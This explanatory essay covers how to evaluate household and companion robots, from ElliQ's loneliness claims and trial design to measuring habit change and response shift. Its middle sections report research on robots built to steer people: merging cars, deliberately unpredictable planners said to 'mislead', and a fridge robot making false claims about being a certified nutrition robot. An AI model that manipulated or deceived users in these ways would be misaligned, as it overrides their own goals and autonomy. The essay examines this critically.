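OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (2023) reports that Worrell had also put down a deposit on a place in an assisted-living facility near her daughter, but cancelled it after getting ElliQ and a medical alert wristwatch because she now felt confident enough to stay at home. The watch may have had more to do with this than the robot. Staying at home was one of her last goals in life, so the decision may well have been a good one, but that depends partly on the robot being as useful in an emergency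 as she expects. An evaluator should ask about decisions like this, because asking how much she likes ElliQ won't reveal them.

ElliQ can also get in the way of human company. Fortune (2023) reported that a New York widow credited it with helping her through her grief and giving her somebody to talk to, but was frustrated that it interrupted her conversations with other people whenever someone said its name.

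These accounts are believable, and they suggest measuring pills taken, visits made, and moves postponed. They can't show how common the changes are. Reporters and agencies tend to find people who like their robots, and nobody recorded how often Divelbiss took her pills before hers arrived.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

In 2023, Greg Olsen, the head of New York State's Office for the Aging, credited its ElliQ programme with a 95% reduction in loneliness (WAMC, 2023). The figure probably means that about 95% of those who answered a survey said ElliQ had made them less lonely, in some cases perhaps only a little. *The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023), a post on the company's blog about an overlapping survey, says ElliQ reduced loneliness "for 95.9% of respondents", which is the share of people who improved rather than the amount by which their loneliness fell.

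Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) give the most detail in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, although some of them work for the company. The New York figure came from the state agency and covered 107 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, so it left out anyone who gave up sooner. The researchers mention no comparison with people who didn't have the robot, and they call for randomised trials.

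The wider survey covered several programmes and included some of the same New Yorkers. Of the 278 people surveyed, 173 responded, and they had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. When asked whether having ElliQ around made them feel less lonely, 80% of respondents chose "agree" or "strongly agree". The company's 95.9% comes from the same number of responses, so it probably includes people who agreed only mildly. All the respondents were users, so Andruszkiewicz's description of them as a "randomized group of users" doesn't help to show what would have happened without ElliQ.

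ElliQ itself presented the survey questions. The people in Pittsburgh felt awkward taking a cookie before a robot had finished talking, so some ElliQ owners may well have felt awkward telling their companion that it hadn't helped. A researcher could avoid this by having someone unconnected with the robot ask the questions, and by asking about loneliness both before and after the robot arrives.

ICAA's trade notice *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* describes a pilot with more than 800 New Yorkers, but Fortune reported in late September 2023 that just over 300 of a planned 834 had received the robot. The 95% figure therefore describes a small, fairly committed group. It is reasonable evidence that most people who keep ElliQ for a month and answer its questions believe it helps, but it cannot be used to estimate how much loneliness a new programme would prevent.

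*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom got an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression changed significantly more favourably in the group with the robot. The review also lists a study of the Hyodol robot in which the improvements were too small to rule out chance.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* describes a trial around Tokyo in which researchers randomly assigned lonely people who lived alone to receive a small robot called BOCCO emo, either immediately or after a wait. The people still waiting provide an estimate of how lonely participants would be without the robot. However, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* explains that human operators took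 part in the robot's conversations, so any benefit would be partly due to them.

Such trials are also short. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools eight studies with 611 participants, and none of their programmes ran for more than 12 weeks. Given what happened with Hyodol between the third and sixth months, these trials can't show whether a benefit lasts for a year.

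### A care robot that people mostly showed to visitors

In 2015, seven Swedish women aged 76 to 90 each spent three weeks with Hobbit, a prototype care robot with an arm, a touch screen and a head with eyes. It could remind them about appointments, play music and, in principle, pick things up from the floor. Every three hours it patrolled the home to check that the woman was all right. *Implications of Doing Research on Socially Assistive Robots in Real Homes* (Frennert, Eftring and Östlund, 2017) reports on the trial, drawing on interviews, diaries and observation.

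The women had expected something like a butler and wanted to talk with it. When it failed to understand them, they tried different voices and dialects, then switched to the touch screen. They also came to want things they had probably not thought about beforehand, such as a smaller robot and a way to turn it off. They couldn't turn it off themselves because the development team had to recalibrate it after every restart. Frennert and colleagues conclude that the women's needs and wants changed during the trial. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure preferences before and after, and much of what they describe is people learning what a faulty machine was like. The women's faith in future robots hardly changed.

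The women often acted differently from what they said. They praised Hobbit for having television, games and audiobooks in one place, but mostly went on using their own televisions and computers. In one session, the robot failed to find a glasses case on the floor, and its owner sent it back to its dock and used her own gripper. When they were alone, the women returned to their usual routines and tried the robot every day or every few days because they thought the researchers expected it. They used it most when they had visitors.

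One woman said it had become easier to invite friends over because they looked at the robot instead of her home or the food. The benefit was real, but it came from having something new to show people and from taking part in a study. The *novelty effect* can improve a person's social life as well as her ratings, and the improvement may disappear once all her friends have seen the robot.

All seven thought that robots like this were for people older, frailer or lonelier than themselves. An evaluator who asks such a person whether the robot is useful may hear how useful she thinks it would be to someone else. It would be better to ask when she last used it and what for.

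### Paro and the newest talking companions

Paro is a soft robotic baby seal that responds when people stroke it but can't hold a conversation. Its designers meant it to calm older people with dementia, often in care homes. Broadbent and colleagues credit it with reducing loneliness, and Frennert and colleagues cite studies in which care-home residents felt less lonely and less depressed when staff used it.

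People often repeat a story about a care-home resident who would not sleep without Paro, the robotic seal. Before relying on it, a reader would need to know who observed the resident, for how long, and how well the resident slept before. The story fits equally well with successful treatment, if Paro helped someone who had slept badly for years, and with dependence, if the resident used to sleep well and now couldn't without it. Even with good records, one resident's case could show only that such an attachment is possible, not how often it happens.

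More recent companion robots use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In a 2026 study, researchers asked 17 older people in London and eight patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about a robot of this kind. The scoping review reports that participants saw value in its company but worried about slow replies, awkward turn-taking, shallow conversation, privacy and the risk that it would replace human contact. The study collected opinions, so it can't show whether the robot made anyone less lonely. It suggests that a language model alone doesn't remove the complaints people had about older robots, such as RoBoHoN's stilted conversation.

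### How companions differ from cleaning robots

A Roomba's owner usually decides when it runs, but a companion robot that starts conversations affects how much people use it, so high usage is weaker evidence that they want it. ElliQ's maker reported that New Yorkers interacted with the robot more than 30 times a day, and its chief executive told investors of a later average of 41. An evaluator would need to know how many of these exchanges the person started, how many they cut short, and how often they answered just to be polite.

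ElliQ's habit of speaking first may also be most of its appeal. When Intuition Robotics (2022) asked users which behaviours made the robot feel like company, asking how they were doing or about their lives came first, followed by greetings and goodbyes. Listening when they needed to talk came sixth. A robot that spoke up less might therefore annoy fewer people but comfort fewer too. Broadbent and colleagues found that the unprompted talk surprised or annoyed some users, and that ElliQ best suited people who lived alone and didn't consider themselves socially active.

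A vacuum can use a stored floor plan to clean better, but a companion robot can use what it remembers about a bad night or a friend's illness to make a suggestion harder to refuse. Not all users accept this. The New York widow didn't tell ElliQ anything too personal, and Worrell's son was uneasy that the company knew when his mother slept.

Most people in the vacuum studies could notice that the robot was a nuisance, say so and put it away, but some users of companion and care robots may find this harder. Someone who is lonely may put up with a lot from a robot that is the only voice they hear at home, and someone with memory problems may not be able to compare this month with last year. Relatives can help notice problems, but they may want different things from the robot. In the RoBoHoN interviews, requests were mainly for safety alerts and monitoring, and the women themselves often had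 none. A care provider who asks only the family could buy a robot for monitoring when the woman using it mainly wanted it to say good morning.

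## How a robot's presence and movements influence people

A robot can change what people do without saying anything. If it mops the kitchen at six, someone who meant to cook then will eat later or order a pizza. The robot hasn't persuaded her of anything, and she may not think of this as influence.

### What a body adds

A robot in the kitchen takes up space and determines when the room is free. If it has arms, it can also move things, making some choices easier than others. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot arm that turns a cup before handing it over so that the person takes it with a steadier grip. The person could still grab it differently, but few people would bother. A robot that unpacks the shopping could have a similar effect by leaving the apples on the table and putting the biscuits on a high shelf.

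People also react to a robot's body as a social presence. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) describes how robots communicate through distance, posture, gaze and touch. A glance can draw attention to an object, and a robot in the wrong place can seem threatening. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a body might make personalised behaviour more influential, because people may find the behaviour harder to overlook and may be more inclined to see it as intentional or caring.

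A robot's physical effects on people are easy to see, as when it blocks their way. Its social effects are less obvious, and researchers have tested them by comparing robots with characters on screens.

### Do robots persuade better than screens?

In the laboratory they often do, although much of the evidence is about something other than persuasion. Deng and colleagues reviewed 65 experiments, published from 2003 to 2017, that compared a physical robot with a virtual or bodiless agent. The results favoured the robot outright in 63.1% of them and on balance in another 15.4%. A further 15.4% found no difference, and 6.1% favoured the alternative. People had a better impression of the robot in 43 of the 57 experiments that measured this. They performed better with the robot in 37 experiments, about the same in 12 and worse in three. (These add up to 52, although the review gives the total as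 57.)

"Performance" in the review covers many measures, including how many moves people needed to solve a puzzle. In one experiment that tested obedience more directly, people were more likely to throw books in the bin when the request came from a robot in the room than when it came from a screen. But a robot that led older adults in chair exercises was among those that made no difference to performance.

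In another of the experiments, people chose to spend more time with a robot than with a virtual version of it and found the robot less annoying, but their ratings of the two did not reflect this. Snackbot's personal remarks likewise got people to do more of what it asked without making them more satisfied. To find out whether a body makes a robot more persuasive, evaluators should therefore observe what people do.

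The review probably overstates the advantage somewhat. Twenty-four of the experiments had fewer than 30 participants, most were short and took place in laboratories, and experiments that find no effect are harder to publish. Deng and colleagues also expect first impressions of a robot's body to matter less once people have seen what it can do.

The evidence on trust is weaker. Van Maris, Lehmann and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of a Robot's Embodiment*, had people do a shared task with either a robot or a virtual agent in ten sessions over six weeks. People trusted the robot and the virtual agent equally. Trust rose over the six weeks, probably by about as much for both, since the thesis version, *The Influence of a Robot's Embodiment on Trust*, reports no interaction with time. Kontogiorgos, van Waveren and colleagues (2020), in *Embodiment Effects in Interactions with Failing Robots*,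 compared a robot with a smart speaker. According to Andriella and colleagues, this study also found no difference in trust, but people were more willing to keep using the robot than the speaker after a failure.

Other studies do find that people trust robots more. In *Blind Trust*, Vattheuer, Baecker and colleagues (2020) found that people trusted a humanoid kiosk more than an ordinary one, and that its errors damaged their trust less. Andriella and colleagues cite healthcare research in which people followed instructions more, and trusted their source more, when the instructions came from a robot than when they came from a tablet. A full body may not be necessary, since families in a study that Zewe describes in *Hey Alexa are you trustworthy* thought a device more competent and engaging if it turned towards whoever was speaking.

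Looking more human does not reliably make a robot more persuasive. The literature review in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) lists four studies that varied how human a robot seemed and found no significant effect on compliance. The robot's words mattered more. People complied more with coercive language than with offers of reward, and more with emotional appeals than with logical ones. A company that kept whichever phrases got the most compliance might therefore end up with a robot that coerces people and plays on their emotions.

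A robot in the room probably gets more attention than a screen and somewhat more compliance, at least at first, but it doesn't automatically earn more trust. People's tolerance of a failing robot may matter more in a home, because they may keep following a robot when they would have given up on a speaker with the same faults.

### A car that merges to slow the driver behind

Some engineers design robots to choose movements for their effect on people. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) call a robot's policy influential if it has a higher expected total reward than the robot's original policy and the person behaves differently in response to it. Influence in this sense is close to *steering*.

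The main example is a self-driving car that shares a road with a human driver. The engineers reward the car for slowing her down and penalise it for crashing. An established planning method treats the encounter as a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game. The car moves first, on the assumption that the driver will respond in whatever way is best for her. It chooses the actions *a* that maximise R(*a*, g(*a*)), where R is its total reward and g(*a*) is the driver's predicted response.

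Suppose the driver goes at speed 10 on a clear road and at 5 if she brakes. These speeds are made up, but the scoring follows the researchers'. She gets a point for each unit of speed and loses 100 for a crash. The car loses a point for each unit of her speed and 10 for a crash.

| The car's move | If the driver keeps going | If the driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | Driver 10, car −10 | Driver 5, car −5 |
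| Merges in front of her | Driver −90, car −20 | Driver 5, car −5 |

If the car stays in its lane, the human driver will keep going and the car will score −10. If the car merges, she will brake to avoid a crash and the car will score −5. So the car merges, and because its model of her never changes, it does so every time they meet.

In 2022, Sagheb and colleagues had 45 people online and 10 people in a driving simulator meet a car of this kind 36 times, on a motorway, at a crossroads and at a roundabout. By the end, the online participants passed the car more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely given way to begin with. The simulator drivers got further along the road in all three settings. They had already practised without the robot until they drove expertly, so they probably improved by learning what the car would do and finding ways round it, not just by driving better.

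### Planning for people who adapt

The 2025 framework adds this learning to the car's model of the driver. Her next action depends on the traffic and on her current strategy, *z*, which might be cautious or aggressive. Her strategy depends partly on what the car has just done and on her rules for responding, *φ*, such as "if it cuts in, brake". The rules also change, more slowly, as she gets to know the car. Writing *s* for the traffic, *c* for the car's action, *h* for hers, and a prime for the next step:

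- *h* = π(*s*, *z*)
- *z*′ = g₁(*s*, *c*, *h*, *z*, *φ*)
- *φ*′ = g₂(*s*, *c*, *h*, *φ*)

Earlier methods left out the third line. The car cannot observe *z* or *φ*, so it estimates how likely each possibility is and updates the estimates as it watches her drive. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over the whole series of encounters.

Planning this way can make the car hold back. In one simulation, a driver became more aggressive if the car had merged in front of her in more than three of their last six encounters. A car with a fixed model could not predict this change and crashed more often. A car that allows for the change can skip a merge so that she will still brake in later encounters. As with the takeover of Marta's laundry, it accepts a lower score now to get a higher one later.

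Sagheb and colleagues tested the method with 20 people in a driving simulator. Each person met three versions of the car 30 times on a motorway and 30 times at a crossroads. One version used the fixed model, one added random noise to that model's actions, and one used the new framework. All three slowed people down or got across first in the early encounters, but only the new version still did so reliably at the end. People found it the hardest to predict and said it had changed their own driving the most. It also had the fewest collisions at the crossroads.

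In 2022, Sagheb and colleagues found that being hard to predict helped a robot. They gave a robot extra reward for keeping people unsure whether it would try to avoid a collision. They acknowledged that such a robot may "mislead" people, whereas designers normally try to make a robot's intentions clear. In their experiment, eleven people walked back and forth across a room while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. One version of the drone always backed off at the same distance, and the other switched at random between backing off early and late. Over 25 crossings with each version, the unpredictable drone spent less time reversing. People seemed to push past the predictable drone more as they got used to it, but this could be due to chance. The 2025 paper includes the same drone study, so the study should count only once.

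### What unpredictability costs

People don't enjoy dealing with an unpredictable machine. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that estimates what another driver believes about it. The estimate ranges from 0, if she expects the car to push in, to 1, if she expects it to give way. A setting called β controls how the car tries to shape this belief. At β = 1, it tries to keep her unsure while seeming slightly assertive. At β = 0, it tries to be easy to read and accommodating. In both cases, the planner first rules out moves it rates as too risky.

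An adaptive version switches between the two. It becomes unpredictable if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or if the driver's estimated belief rises above 0.7, and it goes back once both have improved. Thirty people drove against each version 20 times and rated their agreement with statements about it from 1 to 7:

| Version | Median trust | Median comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 5 | 5 |
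| Adaptive | 3 | 4 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 |

Drivers increasingly took advantage of the car that was easy to predict. The adaptive car held them back about as well as the unpredictable one and lost less trust, although its trust score was still only 3 out of 7. In this case the ratings do show a problem, since people disliked the cars that influenced them most, possibly because the influence worked against what they were trying to do.

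The evidence that a robot must be unpredictable to keep its influence is weaker. Mun and colleagues draw that conclusion from a simulation in which an assertive but easy-to-read car did no better than an accommodating one. However, they had programmed the simulated driver to become aggressive whenever she was sure what the car would do, so the result largely followed from that assumption. In the tests with people, the predictable drone and the easy-to-read car both gave way. Perhaps people exploit robots that back down, and would learn to wait for one that firmly and predictably took its turn. None of these studies tested that on people.

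### Two ways to read this research

Research on how robots influence people can be seen as necessary for coordination. A car that never gets anyone to make room can't merge, and a home robot that always retreats may never get down the hall while the children are up. Since robots will influence people anyway, engineers may do better to model the influence than to ignore it. A robot that can predict how its behaviour will change someone could, in principle, use that prediction to avoid doing so. Sagheb and colleagues present their work as a step towards robots that take account of their unintended effects on people.

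The researchers write about regulating influence, but in their experiments this meant maintaining it. None of the experiments rewarded a car for leaving the driver's habits unchanged and tested whether it could do so.

The more worrying reading of this research is that it shows how to get past people's ability to adapt, which protects them. Suppose that Marta wants to go on ironing and her robot earns more reward when she doesn't. It starts on the shirts at nine, so she learns to get up and iron at eight. A robot with a fixed model of her then fails to stop her. A robot that models how she adapts might start at a different time each day, or leave her the shirts for a week until she stops getting up early. The mathematics is the same whether the robot is trying to protect her routine or wear it down. Only the reward differs, so a company that gives a robot this kind of model should be much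 more careful about what it rewards.

### From the road to a year at home

The drivers and pedestrians in these studies had good reason to resist the car's influence, because they scored points for going fast while the car scored points for slowing them down. At home, robots often encourage behavior that is convenient for people. Roomba owners, for example, made a habit of clearing the floor. Influence that fades over 36 encounters with an obstructive car might therefore grow over a year with a helpful robot.

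The studies measured whether people gave way, which is weak evidence of what they had come to want. Many of the participants were young, and they met the robots a few dozen times. A person at home can shut an annoying robot in a cupboard. She may also stop paying attention to it, which a driver can't safely do.

The planning methods would be hard to use in a home for now. Each extra person adds another hidden strategy and set of rules to estimate, and Sagheb and colleagues say that exact planning becomes intractable as these increase. Mun and colleagues' car planned each step in about a tenth of a second, but it tracked only one belief and a two-part strategy for one driver. The difficulty of planning offers limited reassurance, because a company that keeps whichever software version earns more renewals can find ways to have a lasting influence on customers without modelling them at all.

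The driving results are still a reason to be cautious about short trials of robots. A robot that changes what people do in the first week may have lost its influence by the second month, or it may have started a routine that lasts for years.

### A robot in the refrigerator

In the closest household example, the robot was designed to influence people. In *Relational Appliances*, Bickmore, Arjmand and Terzioglu (2026) put a human-sized robotic head inside a refrigerator to encourage healthier snacking. In a furnished laboratory flat, 21 people, nearly all students, watched half an hour of comedy clips with five breaks, and had to fetch a snack in each break. The refrigerator held seven healthy and seven unhealthy products. The robot recommended something healthy to 13 people and only chatted about refrigerators with the other eight. A hidden operator triggered its lines.

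Refrigerator doors usually stay open for only about seven seconds, so a robot meant to help people eat better tried to persuade them immediately. It warned one person that the yoghurt was about to run out, and told another that it had chilled the water "just for you". It introduced itself as a "certified nutrition robot", which presumably wasn't true. Even if such statements work, that doesn't settle whether a robot should make them.

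People took the recommended snack 54.9% of the time, compared with the 21.3% that the researchers expected by chance from the choices of the group that only chatted. They also chose faster, in 14 seconds instead of 21. They picked something healthy 73.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% in the chat group, but with so few people the difference could be chance. A company that judged the robot by compliance would count it as a success when someone took the recommended yoghurt, even if she would otherwise have had fruit and her diet was no better.

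People who cared less about a healthy diet followed the advice more often. This could be good, since they may have had the most to gain, but it also means the robot had the most effect on people who least shared the goal of its advice. The group that received recommendations rated the robot more useful than the other group did (5.7 against 4.0 out of 7), though both groups reported similar rapport with it.

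The robot influenced some people without speaking. One person in the group that only chatted saw it looking at the yoghurt and wondered whether to eat some. Others said they felt watched, which made some of them choose more carefully and others uneasy. A few felt mildly guilty when they ignored the advice, although the operator kept the robot's comments neutral. Several were glad not to have to decide, and 13 of the 17 who answered said they would want the robot at home.

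Bickmore and colleagues did not compare the head with a voice or a note on the door, so they can't tell how much the body contributed. Five snacks in one sitting also can't show whether people would keep listening. They might learn to ignore the robot, as drivers learned to get around the merging car, or they might get used to opening the refrigerator without deciding what they want.

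## Measuring whether habits, expectations or preferences have changed

Most of the studies described so far show that people liked a robot, used it or did what it asked, but few can show how living with it changed them. To measure such changes, a researcher needs to record people's routines before the robot arrives and keep measuring after the novelty has worn off, with separate measures for habits, expectations, skills and preferences. The researcher also needs to take the robot away for a while and to follow similar homes without one. None of the household studies among them did all of this.

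### Before the robot arrives

The Georgia Tech team first visited each home about a week before delivering its Roomba. They asked who cleaned, how often, when and with what, and they photographed the rooms. On each later visit, they brought back the household's floor plan so that people could mark where the robot had run. One household expected the robot to do most of the vacuuming, but *Robots in the Wild* reports that their later marks showed they used it only to clean particular spots. Another household didn't want the researchers to see the upstairs rooms, where the robot ran most, so the researchers had to rely on the plan instead of a tour.

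A record like this means nobody has to rely on memory to know how the household used to live. It requires an extra visit, though, and questions about cleaning may prompt some cleaning. A week may also be too short, because people who know a robot is coming may already be putting off the vacuuming. A month of records, starting before the household has a delivery date, would reduce this problem and include jobs done only every few weeks.

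The researcher should record people's standards too. Marta, for example, could sort photographs of ironed shirts into those she would wear and those she would iron again. If next year she accepts a shirt that she rejects today, her standard has changed, whatever rating she gives the robot.

### Habits, expectations, skills and preferences

The Georgia Tech team tracked habits with a card listing 11 things people do with a Roomba, such as cleaning, naming it and dressing it up. One household ticked ten of them after two weeks and none, including cleaning, at the end. Most households ticked "watch it for fun" at two weeks, but hardly any did at six months.

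Open questions worked less well as time went on, because people stop noticing their routines. After two months, one woman said she didn't keep track of how she used the Roomba, just as she didn't keep track of how she used her refrigerator. The team also handed out cameras and scrapbooks for people to use as diaries, but only one person in the first four households recorded anything. The team then asked people to email them about unusual events, and seven did. These emails are a good way to learn about accidents but a poor way to learn about routines, which are not unusual events.

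Guilt also distorted the answers. When the researchers asked one household why it had barely run the robot, the family talked about how they should have used it more. On the last visit, the team instead showed people a picture of the Roomba and asked when it made sounds. Most regular users could describe the start, stop and low-battery sounds, while some others didn't know it made any noise. Factual questions like this are an easy way to check what people say about using the robot.

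The robot's logs are another check. *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage* (Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park, 2022) combined logs with older adults' descriptions of living with a robot. However, logs don't record what people do by hand, and they can make people suspicious. The Georgia Tech team left its Roombas unmodified, but when one broke down, its owner still accused the researchers of programming it to fail.

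Expectations are easiest to measure as predictions. A researcher could ask Marta what she would do if the robot broke down on Friday, and who would help her. Recording her answers early is useful because people can be wrong about themselves. De Graaf's *Living with robots* found that people at first denied they would form any relationship with a robot, but some said they had formed one after living with it.

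A researcher has to watch a person do the job to measure whether their skills have changed. To measure preferences, the researcher should offer a choice between options that are about equally easy, because what people do every day may only show what is convenient. For example, Marta could have one week in which the robot carries the basket while she irons and another in which it does everything, and then choose between them.

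Separate measurements keep a researcher from mistaking a new habit for a new preference, or a lost skill for satisfaction. They also make visits longer and more intrusive, and some people will find it humiliating to be tested on their own stairs.

### How the date of measurement decides the verdict

*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016) reports on 70 robots that researchers in the Netherlands placed in people's homes for up to six months. The robot, Karotz, was shaped like a rabbit, stood 30 centimetres tall, and could read out the news and weather, play the radio and give reminders. The researchers used questionnaires and interviews at six points. People's ratings fell at first and rose later, so an evaluator who measured only the fall or only the rise would have misjudged the robot's success.

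The researchers say their result fits the *mere-exposure effect*, in which people come to like something new as they grow familiar with it. *Sharing a life with Harvey*, an earlier study that placed a robot with elderly people for three ten-day visits, also found that familiarity raised their ratings of its usefulness, intelligence and sociability. If mere exposure explains the result, a company can't take a rising score as evidence that its robot has improved, since people would have come to like it more anyway.

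But the Karotz may also have become more useful. Its owners could change its settings and install new applications, and after six months one student said it was "completely adjusted to me". A researcher could separate this explanation from mere exposure by looking at owners who never changed the settings, since mere exposure should raise their ratings too.

People dropping out can produce the same rise. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2018), in *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*, describe the interviews from this study:

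| When | People interviewed |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks before the robot arrived | 21 |
| The day it arrived | 21 |
| 2 weeks after | 18 |
| 1 month after | 17 |
| 2 months after | 13 |
| 6 months after | 7 |

The questionnaire ratings may have risen partly because people who had rejected the robot had left the study by two months. Those who remained were more positive about its benefits. For example, if seven of ten owners always rate a robot 6 and the other three always rate it 3, the average is 5.1. If the three unhappy owners leave, the average rises to 6, although nobody has changed their mind.

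An evaluator should compare early and late ratings only among people who gave both, and should keep interviewing people who stop using the robot. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), a Dutch team examined why people stopped. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to keep people at first, and useful and more socially capable to keep them for longer.

The Georgia Tech team recommends waiting at least two months before measuring change. Between two and six months, they saw little change in how people used the Roomba, apart from more technical problems. One household, though, began using it regularly only in the fifth month, when they took it to their cottage. De Graaf and colleagues also say the novelty wears off at about two months, but most of their participants had not settled into steady use by then. They cite research in which new habits took an average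 of 66 days to form, ranging from 18 days for drinking a glass of water to 254 days for doing 50 push-ups after morning coffee.

Six months is probably a sensible minimum for a study of a robot that takes over a chore, and a year is better if people might lose a skill. Longer studies cost more, and more participants drop out. The company may also update the software several times during the study, so the researcher has to freeze the version or record every change.

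### Homes without the robot

Even a year of careful records can't show what would have happened without the robot. The best way to estimate that is to randomly assign willing households to get the robot now or to wait, and to measure both groups the same way. This accounts for ageing, the seasons and researchers' attention. Including a waiting group roughly doubles the number of homes to visit, and some of its members will drop out.

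Suppose that after a year, 100 of 400 people with a laundry robot can no longer carry a basket upstairs, compared with 60 of 400 people without one. The robot probably accounts for about 40 of the 100 cases, but nobody can say which 40. A care provider can therefore use a comparison group to estimate how the robot affects people like Marta, but not to determine whether it is the reason Marta can't manage the stairs.

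*Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to be near people*, by Lee, Atrash and colleagues, describes how Amazon tested two versions of a feature that makes its Astro robot keep people company. Amazon recruited 12 employees who worked on the product, most of whom already used an Astro at home. Everyone had the old version for at least a week and then the new one for about as long. Six people gave usable satisfaction ratings, which were higher for the new version. The robot detected people during 54 of 302 hours with the new version, up from 36 of 314 with the old one.

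The test was a reasonable way to find out whether the robot had become better at finding people. The team acknowledges the fixed order, the small sample and the lack of a benchmark, and explains that it wanted to improve the product, not produce a general finding. But the test can't show whether the robot changed its owners. It was too short, and because the order was fixed, any change in the owners over the two weeks would look like an effect of the new version.

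### A period without the robot

Taking the robot away shows whether people can still manage without it, which ratings cannot show. Researchers should compare how people cope during this period with records from before the robot arrived, not with the last week they had it, because anyone would miss a machine that did the laundry. A person has become dependent only if they now cope worse than they did before they had the robot, and worse than similar people who never had one.

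The break from the robot has to be long enough that she can't put off the washing until it ends, which probably means at least two weeks. Her behaviour in the first days mostly reflects annoyance. Later, researchers can see whether she goes back to ironing, asks her son for help, pays someone or wears creased shirts.

Taking the robot away temporarily is the hardest step to justify to participants. Someone who relies on it for medication reminders could come to harm, and a lonely person may be upset to lose a companion. Researchers should get consent before the study starts, arrange other help, and end the break early if it goes badly. If a break is too risky even with these precautions, they can supervise participants doing tasks for an afternoon with the robot switched off, though this is a weaker substitute.

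### Response shift

None of these steps solves the problem that people may change the standard by which they rate. Health researchers call this *response shift*. It helps explain why people with life-threatening illnesses sometimes report a stable or improving quality of life. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define it as an effect that occurs when a change in scores is not fully explained by a change in the thing the scores are meant to measure. They discuss three possible causes:

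- *Recalibration* is a change in what the numbers mean to a person. Someone rates her back pain 5 out of 10, then has a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain 3.
- *Reprioritisation* is a change in what matters most to her. After a crash that leaves her disabled, friendships may count for more in her quality of life, and physical ability for less.
- *Reconceptualisation* is a change in what she takes the question to be about. After a depression, she may count exhaustion as part of her mental health.

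Marta might rate her independence differently because she now compares herself with frailer neighbours, cares less about housework, or has decided that independence means not having to ask her son for help.

Using a comparison group doesn't solve the problem that people's standards for rating themselves can change. As *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* explains, comparing self-ratings assumes that both groups judge themselves by the same internal standard. If living with a robot changes that standard, it changes only for the people with robots, so the two groups' ratings can't be compared directly.

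### The then-test

The *then-test* is the best-known attempt to correct for response shift. The person rates how she is now, then looks back and rates her earlier state again. Because she makes both judgements in one sitting, she should be using the same standard for both.

Howard and colleagues proposed the test in 1979, after studying a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard's team suspected that the participants' idea of what counts as dogmatic had changed.

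Suppose that Marta rates her satisfaction with her independence from 1 to 10:

| What she rates | When she rates it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Her independence before the robot | Before the robot | 5 |
| Her independence after a year | After a year | 6 |
| Her independence before the robot | After a year | 7 |

The usual comparison gives a gain of 1 (6 − 5), while the then-test gives a loss of 1 (6 − 7). If the then-test is right, Marta's ratings have become 2 points more generous, since she now gives a 7 to the situation she once rated 5. Her present 6 would be about a 4 by her old standard.

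However, Marta may remember last year as better than it was. Vanier and colleagues describe a theory that people infer their past state from their present one and their beliefs about how things change. If Marta believes that everyone loses independence at her age, she will assume that she had more of it a year ago. Her original 5 may then have been a fair score, and the gain of 1 may be real. Her three scores would be the same under either explanation, so we can't tell from them which is right.

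Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, tested the then-test, in which people rate their earlier state in retrospect. They asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered seven questions before and after radiotherapy. The method relies on patients reasoning the same way in the then-test as when they rate their current state. On four of the five aspects compared, however, their reasoning differed more between those two ratings than between the ordinary before and after ratings, though mostly by small margins. Memory was a bigger problem, as only 60 of 162 then-test answers referred to the same period as the original answer and described it similarly.

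One woman rated her current quality of life 3, comparing it with her life before cancer. She then rated the week before treatment 7, comparing it with how she felt now. A man rating his earlier health repeated the 5 he had just given his current health. These patients had to think back only about six weeks, while Marta would have to think back a year.

Researchers still often use the then-test. More than half of the studies in *The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes*, a review of cancer research, used it. Some statistical methods don't require people to remember anything. One method compared in *Critical examination of current response shift methods* tests whether scores drift from a model's predictions, but it needs at least three measurements and describes groups rather than individuals.

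The then-test is best used as a warning. If it disagrees with the ordinary comparison, the researcher should find out why before reporting either result. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* gives the example of a patient who rates his current health 5 out of 10 and his health six months earlier 9. His doctor's file shows he rated it 3 at the time. When the doctor reads out the old notes, the patient remembers how anxious he had been, but insists that his other symptoms are worse now. The notes are more helpful than the scores, so a researcher should record the reasons for Marta's first 5 as well as the number.

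### Checking what the person can still do

Vanier and colleagues warn that response shift is especially likely with questions such as how difficult it is to walk up a flight of stairs. Someone who has stopped using the stairs may truthfully answer that they give her no trouble, so it is better to watch her climb them.

A researcher could test Marta before the robot arrives and again after six and twelve months, asking her to carry a basket up from the cellar, iron a shirt and pick the right setting for a wool jumper. The researcher would fill the basket to the same weight each time, so that a change in her standards can't affect the result.

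If she fails, a few practice sessions would help show what she has lost. She may remember the wool setting after one reminder, but strength takes longer to rebuild and may not come back. But regular tests are also practice, so they may preserve some of the skill they are meant to check.

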